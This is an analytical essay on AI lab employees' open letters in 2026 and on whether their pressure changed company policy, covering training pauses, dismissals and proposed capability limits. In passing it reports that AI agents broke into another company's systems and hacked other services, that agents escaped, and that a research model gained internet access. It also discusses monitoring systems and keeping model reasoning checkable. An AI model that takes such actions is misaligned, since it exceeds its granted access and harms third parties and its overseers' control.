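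These rates are minimum estimates of support, because employees who did not sign did not necessarily oppose the statement. Many would not have seen it on its first day, and the total had risen by 17% to 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not among the named signatories on launch day, but he told reporters that week that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

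The rates also cannot rank the companies by support, because

signing rate = share of staff who support the request × share of supporters who sign.

Suppose half of Anthropic's staff support the request and 19.6% of those supporters sign, for a signing rate of 9.8%. If two-thirds of OpenAI's staff support it but only 5% of those supporters sign, OpenAI's signing rate is 3.3%, about a third of Anthropic's, despite its greater support. Supporters at Anthropic may have been more likely to sign because their chief executive did, or because more of their colleagues were sharing the link.

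LinkedIn headcounts are an unreliable basis for calculating the share of employees who signed. Some employees have no profile, some former employees have not updated theirs, and contractors may list a company that does not count them as staff. These errors could be large at a company hiring quickly. If Anthropic actually had 7,000 employees, 546 signatures would give a rate of 7.8%; with 4,500 employees, the rate would be about 12%. The published rates are therefore only rough lower bounds.

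The signature counts used as numerators are more reliable. Trask got them by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if they also left a comment. But akrolsmir recorded 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google on the same day, so any overcount must be small. The signers include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer as well as technologists, and LinkedIn counts such staff too.

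A more basic problem with Google's rate is that it appears to divide signatures from all over Google by the headcount of Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Trask labelled the row "Google / DeepMind", and thezvi treats the 10,219 people in the denominator as DeepMind employees. But one signatory is a security officer at Google Cloud, which rents out computing, and only a handful of the named signatories mention DeepMind in their job titles. If half of the 199 signatories work at DeepMind, its signing rate is about 1%. Measured against all of Google, whose parent company had more than 180,000 employees in 2025, the rate is about 0.1%. If the headcount is right, DeepMind's signing rate that evening was at most 1.9%, so 1.9% is not a floor for support there.

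The list opens with chief scientists and co-founders, whose names attract attention in Washington and make it safer for a junior engineer to sign. thezvi observes that the organisers seem to have focused on prominent people, who signed at a much higher rate than the 4% across the three companies.

Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on launch day (24%) were anonymous. Some may have feared future employers, angry strangers or the immigration authorities more than their own managers, and others may dislike publicity.

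### Sincerity and the employer's interest

Signing the 2026 statement by name carried unusually little risk, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed it, so an employee there might even have worried about not signing. For an OpenAI engineer, signing the SB 1047 letter against the company's position was stronger evidence of personal conviction than signing the 2026 statement.

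Critics suspect that the companies had their own reasons to endorse it. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture among the first objections, along with virtue signalling and naivety about China. In AI, the fear is that leading labs will help write rules that keep smaller competitors out. This could happen in at least two ways:

- **Fixed costs.** Suppose that mandatory tests cost a company $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.
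- **A frozen lead.** If everyone has to slow down at once, the companies in front stay in front.

The labs also had an interest in predictable rules. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of one, and had explained little about how it made these decisions. An orderly international process might have looked attractive by comparison.

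In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Google engineer Robert O'Callahan responded to the charge that signatories had ulterior motives. He wrote that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because they would be disturbed to think the signatories mean it.

He may well be right about his colleagues, but sincere people can ask for a rule that would also enrich their employer. Some signatories share the critics' fear. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how governments might use AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. He signed because he thinks a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

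The statement is too vague to show whether capture will occur. The danger would come later, when officials need advice on where to set a limit and most of the people qualified to give it work for the leading labs. Exempting small developers would largely solve the problem of fixed costs, and Amodei has welcomed proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt those from start-ups and universities. His support is some evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge, but these exemptions would not stop regulation from preserving the leading labs' lead.

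Another objection is that the labs are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Whatever its rival does, each lab scores higher by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and score 1, although both would prefer to slow down together. A lab could sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Competition law may also discourage labs from agreeing privately to slow down, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment.

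The objection still has some force because labs don't need permission to prepare. They could publish more about how far they have automated their own research, or start designing ways to check compliance with an agreement, as Schulman proposed.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, rejects a regulator altogether. He called the agency that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks thinks that approval queues would delay models while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. The request for an international effort is meant to deal with China, but the statement does not settle whether China would agree or whether anyone could verify its compliance.

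### Critics who found it too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it played down the danger. As thezvi records, he objected to its opening, which presents a dramatically better future as possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who disagreed over whether a bridge was likely to collapse would close it, and would look foolish if they announced that it might improve people's commutes.

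Soares criticizes the phrase "emerging risks" more sharply. A legislator may take it to mean AI agents breaking into another company, while a signatory may be thinking of machines that displace humanity. He also doubts that better security or oversight would help much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have preferred a mention of the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

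thezvi agrees with Soares about the danger but defends the wording. He thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and that the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. That is a reasonable trade for a campaigner, but it makes the list less useful as evidence of opinion. Soares's version would have had fewer names, and each would have been more informative.

### The letter defending open-weight models

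Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a group of companies published a letter with a different view of safety. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Reports had suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including OpenAI and Google.

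All the signatories are organisations, so the letter is evidence of what companies want, and it does not show how many of their engineers agree. Its case deserves to be taken seriously:

- Open models let a university or a small business use advanced AI without training its own or depending on one supplier.
- Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can find weaknesses first.
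- More people can examine an open model and repair its faults, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.
- If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure and its owner becomes very powerful.

The companies concede that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that others can alter it in ways that are hard to trace. They accept testing and protections against demonstrated harms but oppose "premature restrictions". They see danger in concentrated control, as did the cryptocurrency developers who feared banks and governments, but unlike the cypherpunks they want the state's help, including computing power for researchers and start-ups.

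Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and said he agreed with much of the letter. But he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years at best. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to settle the question.

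Both sides stand to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits if thousands of companies run their own. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open ones undercut its prices. Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. This would protect Anthropic from some competitors, though he says protection from competition has never been his goal. As with the regulatory-capture charge, these interests are a reason to check each side's argument, but they don't refute it.

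A person could consistently support both letters by favouring open release for most models and a coordinated brake for the most capable. OpenAI takes roughly this position, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. But a brake works only on developers who can be found and inspected. If a freely available model became good enough to automate AI research, an agreement among the large labs would not cover everyone who had downloaded it. Extending it to them would require the kind of control that the open-weights companies fear.

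### Which kind of shift took place

Much of the growth in signatures could come from people who did not work at AI companies when the earlier letters came out. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so more than nine-tenths of the workforce that LinkedIn showed in July 2026 must have joined later.

Meta's staff appear to have shifted the most, though at least one of the company's new signatures came from hiring. Time noted that Meta employees were absent from the 2023 statement, and 62 of them had signed the 2026 one by the end of launch day. One of the signatories, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, had already signed in 2023 as a professor at Berkeley.

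People also move between labs. Three of the seven named signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter signed again in 2026. Neel Nanda was still at Google, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before the first letter, were working at Anthropic. If people who worry about safety tend to move to Anthropic, selection could explain part of its higher signing rate.

There is also good evidence that staff have become more willing to speak. All four current OpenAI employees who signed in June 2024 did so anonymously, while most of the OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 gave their names. But the 2024 signatories were criticising the company, and the 2026 signatories were agreeing with it. The comparison shows that people speak more freely when it is safer, not that they would now sign a letter their employer disliked.

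Some signatories describe a change of mind. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that progress was much faster than he had expected even a year before. These statements show changes in how fast people think AI is moving and how much that frightens them, but neither man says he used to oppose regulation. Greater fear may well increase support for rules, as it seems to among nanoscientists.

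An anonymous survey that asked the same employees the same question each year, including those who changed jobs, could separate the three explanations. Until someone runs one, the best substitute is to follow individuals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, when it called only for the option to slow down. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He may have become more worried over the summer, or he may have been just as worried in July and signed a statement milder than his own view.

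## When staff views changed the policy of an AI company

AI companies sometimes do what their employees have publicly asked for, but the employees are not always the reason. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, three weeks after hundreds of its staff called for the means to slow AI development. Its AI agents had also just broken into another company's systems, which could have led to the pause by itself.

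### A test of influence

Staff changed a company's policy if four conditions hold:

1. Staff wanted a particular change.
2. Leaders had chosen otherwise.
3. Leaders then changed course.
4. No other cause was sufficient.

The second condition excludes many cases at AI labs, because leaders and staff there often agree. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what would have happened if staff had kept quiet. Suppose a chatbot company plans to drop its age checks, 300 engineers object, and a week later the company keeps the checks. If nothing else happened that week, the engineers probably caused the reversal. If a regulator also threatened a $50 million fine, that threat alone could explain the reversal.

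The engineers' objection might have been enough without the fine, so a case that fails only the fourth condition is unproven rather than disproved. The test also misses influence without open disagreement, such as when an executive drops a plan because she expects engineers to object, or accepts a researcher's suggestion as soon as she hears it.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change the organisation, which he called "voice". Employees use voice when they argue with a manager, refuse a task or talk to a journalist. Someone who resigns and publicly explains why uses both.

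Managers have more reason to listen to employees who might leave. But those who leave can no longer argue from inside, and Hirschman expected the people who cared most about quality to go first. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to try arguing for change.

OpenAI has lost many of its internal critics this way. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes another series of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams.

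A resignation harms a company more when the person is hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 employees, over 90% of the staff, threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised a job to anyone who did. Altman returned within five days. According to Fortune (2023), the threat of losing so many skilled people ended the attempt to remove him. Investors also wanted him back, but they could not dismiss the board, and the mass departure would have left the company with few staff.

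This may be the greatest power that AI staff have ever exercised. Scarce skills give employees leverage for any goal, and these employees used theirs to overrule a board rather than to obtain a safety rule. The board's job was to hold the company to its mission, and many of the staff stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

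This case passes the test because Google's leaders had wanted the work, the Pentagon had not withdrawn, and no law had changed. Leaked emails showed that the leaders expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. Bad publicity is the main rival explanation, but many of the news stories were about the employees' revolt.

Employees' threat to leave was credible because the first contract was small. If replacing a machine learning engineer cost $300,000, 50 departures would have cost Google as much as the contract's initial $15 million. If Google expected later military contracts, it gave up much more, which would make the concession more impressive.

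Pichai published AI principles a week after the announcement. Under them, Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Employees had therefore won the end of one contract, but Google's promise was narrower than the one they had requested.

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Some employees objected internally, but Google did not restore the pledge.

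By then, its staff had less leverage. Google's parent company had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge was also self-regulation, so the company's leaders, who had written it, could easily withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

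Altman apologised within days of the news site Vox revealing the terms. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. thezvi was still covering the fallout in June, in *OpenAI #8*.

The terms changed because a few people refused them and others gave the details to a journalist. The case easily meets the first and third conditions. The second is less certain because Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could take back equity, although executives had signed company documents that contained this power. Publicity was essential, but the press could hardly have learned of the terms without former staff.

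OpenAI could give way easily because dropping the terms delayed no product and cost no revenue. Keeping them would have worried every current employee with equity, including those it most wanted to retain. The change appears to have lasted. Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 criticised it publicly about a week later, although it is not known what they had signed.

### Requests that companies refused

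The staff letter backing California's SB 1047 did not persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta to stop opposing the bill. It came late, after the legislature had passed the bill and the companies had taken public positions, and the employees who signed it did not threaten to leave.

The companies had more at stake over SB 1047 than in the two successful cases. Google could end its work on Maven by letting one contract expire, whereas the bill would have regulated a company's most important products for years. A small group of employees is much more likely to win a concession that the company can easily make.

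OpenAI later moved towards some of what those employees had wanted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that OpenAI endorsed an approach in Illinois that adds mandatory outside audits to the transparency and reporting requirements in California and New York. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI's lobbying strategy is enough to explain this, though staff may have contributed. Congress was deadlocked, and Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, was trying to set national policy by persuading one state after another, which required supporting some state laws.

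### Staff action in the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same uses. More than 30 people from the two companies later supported Anthropic in a court brief, acting in a personal capacity.

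The Anthropic case does not meet the test's second condition, because the leaders had already chosen what most of the employees who spoke up wanted. The leaders may have held out partly because they feared resignations if they gave in, but the test cannot detect that kind of influence.

OpenAI is a better test because it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. After staff and the public criticized the agreement, OpenAI amended it within days to limit domestic surveillance more explicitly. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, still resigned.

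Some customers were also leaving ChatGPT in protest, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to change the wording regardless of what its staff thought. The employees may have contributed to the new limits, but they did not stop the contract.

### How OpenAI's president stopped funding a super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were early donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. OpenAI employees criticised their donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block such regulation.

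The table combines the accounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Brockmans give $25 million, half of what the super PAC says they will give |
| February 2026 | The super PAC says the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March |
| End of March | The money has not arrived |
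| May | Brockman says he does not agree with all of the group's spending decisions |
| 1 June | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, shows staff a post about political spending, which the company publishes |
| About 11 June | Brockman tells staff on Slack that he has "no plans to donate more at this time" |
| July | A group of employees says it will pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance |
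| 30 September | *The New York Times* reports Brockman's decision |

In its June post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI declared that "no outside political group" spoke for it. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate. It also promised to be open about any change to this approach. The post distanced OpenAI from the super PAC but did not reverse company policy, because it described an existing policy of not donating.

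Employees had wanted Brockman to stop, and he had apparently intended to continue, but he reversed course. His message to staff is unusually direct evidence of why. He explained his decision by saying he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

Some evidence points to other causes. He had missed the first deadline more than two months before he wrote to staff, and he had his own doubts about the group's spending. Yildirim reports that he retreated after intense backlash, and outsiders had criticised him too. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in appearing effective.

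The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz is a rough comparison. It also faced public criticism over Leading the Future but still gave the group $50 million. Unlike Brockman, its partners do not have to persuade thousands of AI researchers to keep working for them. The firm may also care less about criticism, but the contrast suggests that outside pressure alone would not have been enough and that staff pressure was probably decisive.

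Employees' influence cannot have come mainly from their own money, since the $200,000 they pooled was less than 1% of the donation that Brockman withheld. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups supporting him. Bores was a congressional candidate in New York who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman wanted him to lose. These employees showed support for regulation by donating, although they could afford to do so. At Anthropic, workers and executives supported the same side.

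The victory was limited. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and Brockman's words "at this time" left him free to give again.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI made several decisions in August and September 2026 that its more worried employees had reason to welcome. The table lists the pressures that preceded each decision.

| Decision | Staff pressure | Security problem | Other pressure |
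|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some training, announced 18 August | A public statement in July, which 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of a new model's hacking ability | A California law on safety frameworks |
| Altman's remarks to staff about slowing down, around 10 September | Resignations and warnings from researchers | Reports of further escapes by AI agents | A proposed federal pause |
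| Promise of access for outside evaluators, 12 September | The same warnings | An outside investigation of the break-in | Anthropic's decision to expand access |
| Pause in training and evaluation, from 20 September | The same warnings | A research model's access to the internet | The proposed federal pause |

The August decision has the clearest explanation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked four other services.

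Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. This was probably before the staff statement appeared on 28 July. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

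OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Automated detectors look for dangerous behaviour, and if staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. Accepting the extra computing and the interruptions is evidence that the company took the danger seriously, but it does not show who persuaded the company.

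The security problems were enough to explain the August pause. California law may also have influenced the decision, because since January 2026 it has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Ignoring evidence of a "Critical" capability could therefore have brought legal trouble. OpenAI's leaders had already endorsed the July statement, so it is hard to argue that staff overcame their resistance.

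OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI attributed this pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Again, the stated cause is enough to explain the pause on its own. Staff warnings may have made managers quicker to stop, but no public evidence shows that the managers wanted to continue.

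Employees could still have influenced both pauses through their ordinary work. Somebody had to investigate the break-in, measure Astra's abilities and tell managers what the results meant. When a company's leaders act on such advice without a dispute, outsiders cannot tell how much the person who gave it influenced the decision.

### Resignations, remarks and a promise

Staff pressure is easier to see in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his post got 159 million views. According to Common Dreams, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI.

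Other researchers supported Coxon, including some who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "terrifying" and said no single company or country could solve the problem. Coxon had both resigned and spoken out, and his post made it easier for people still inside the labs to speak out too.

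Altman told an all-hands meeting that week that OpenAI might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays this from Bloomberg and adds that Altman thought agreement might be difficult because rivals could refuse. Altman's remarks do not meet the third condition because he had already publicly supported pacing in July and did not commit OpenAI to anything in September.

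Altman was also under political pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In a Data for Progress poll of about 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the bill. If OpenAI feared a compulsory slowdown, a voluntary one would have looked attractive. The company was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slower training would have freed some capacity for customers.

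On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests whether people could lose control of AI systems, can learn much more from internal records and conversations with engineers than from using a finished product. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research examine records of the Hugging Face break-in, but the two organisations described their investigation as "brief".

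NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the promise as a response to safety concerns and says it followed Anthropic's example. A competitor's decision and a public scandal might have produced the promise without pressure from employees, so their influence is unproven. The causes are also hard to separate, because the break-in contributed to Coxon's resignation, according to NPR. His resignation then helped turn a security incident at OpenAI into a national argument about AI.

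### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to develop or release. She had also coined the term "pacing", according to the three researchers' open letter.

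OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

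The researchers call the reasons pretexts. Their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives their version:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He says he followed its policies as they then stood, while managers were still writing new ones for an unprecedented investigation.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of danger. He says senior colleagues supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
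- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to the press about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

The public evidence does not show which version is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but without those details outsiders cannot check its account. Both sides could also be partly right. An employee could share too much with an evaluator in good faith, especially if the rules are unwritten or changing, and the company could then punish that employee more harshly than it would a less troublesome colleague.

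Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to speak. Staff who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal cannot tell which conversations are safe. The company controls the careers of the employees who help to check it, as Boeing did with the delegated engineers who worried about their pay and reviews.

The researchers asked OpenAI to honour its promise to outside evaluators, ensure its models can still be monitored and clarify how employees may work with other organisations. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. This does not show that the researchers influenced policy, because Altman had already made the most concrete of these commitments in September. If OpenAI publishes clear rules for outside contacts, that would be a better example of influence.

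### Limits on AI capability

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present this as a way to preserve human freedom while continuing to build smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the proposal as a plan for labs to agree on limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before each further step.

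Their yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it in an essay on 22 November. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text before it receives any later training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached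 a specified milestone.

The measure is attractive because a lab can calculate it before reinforcement learning gives the model new skills. But neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to verify the results, so a lab under commercial pressure would be reporting its own score on data nobody else could see. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if labs set a number and keep to it, but the word "evolving" allows them to move the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient.

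Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and raising two technical objections. The first is that each lab tests its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. If the limit forbids a loss below 0.80, the same model might score 0.75 on one company's repetitive code and 0.85 on another's more varied code, and only the first company would have to stop.

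He also objects that a limit on this early stage of training would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from later training, which the proposed limit would not cover.

Hundreds of employees wanted a way to slow AI down, but the proposal does not show that they changed OpenAI's policy, because the company had supported the idea since July and a proposal to rivals does not yet bind anyone. The Decoder reports on another post, in which Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development. They also scaled back OpenAI's aim of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then,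 alongside people. The Decoder leaves open whether they scaled it back for technical or social reasons.

A year before he took part in the November proposal, Brockman had been funding a campaign against candidates who wanted stricter rules. He may have changed his mind, or he may have preferred all along limits that labs agree among themselves to limits that legislators impose. Kaplan's reply included a role for evaluators embedded in the labs, similar to what Altman promised in September and what the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to preserve.
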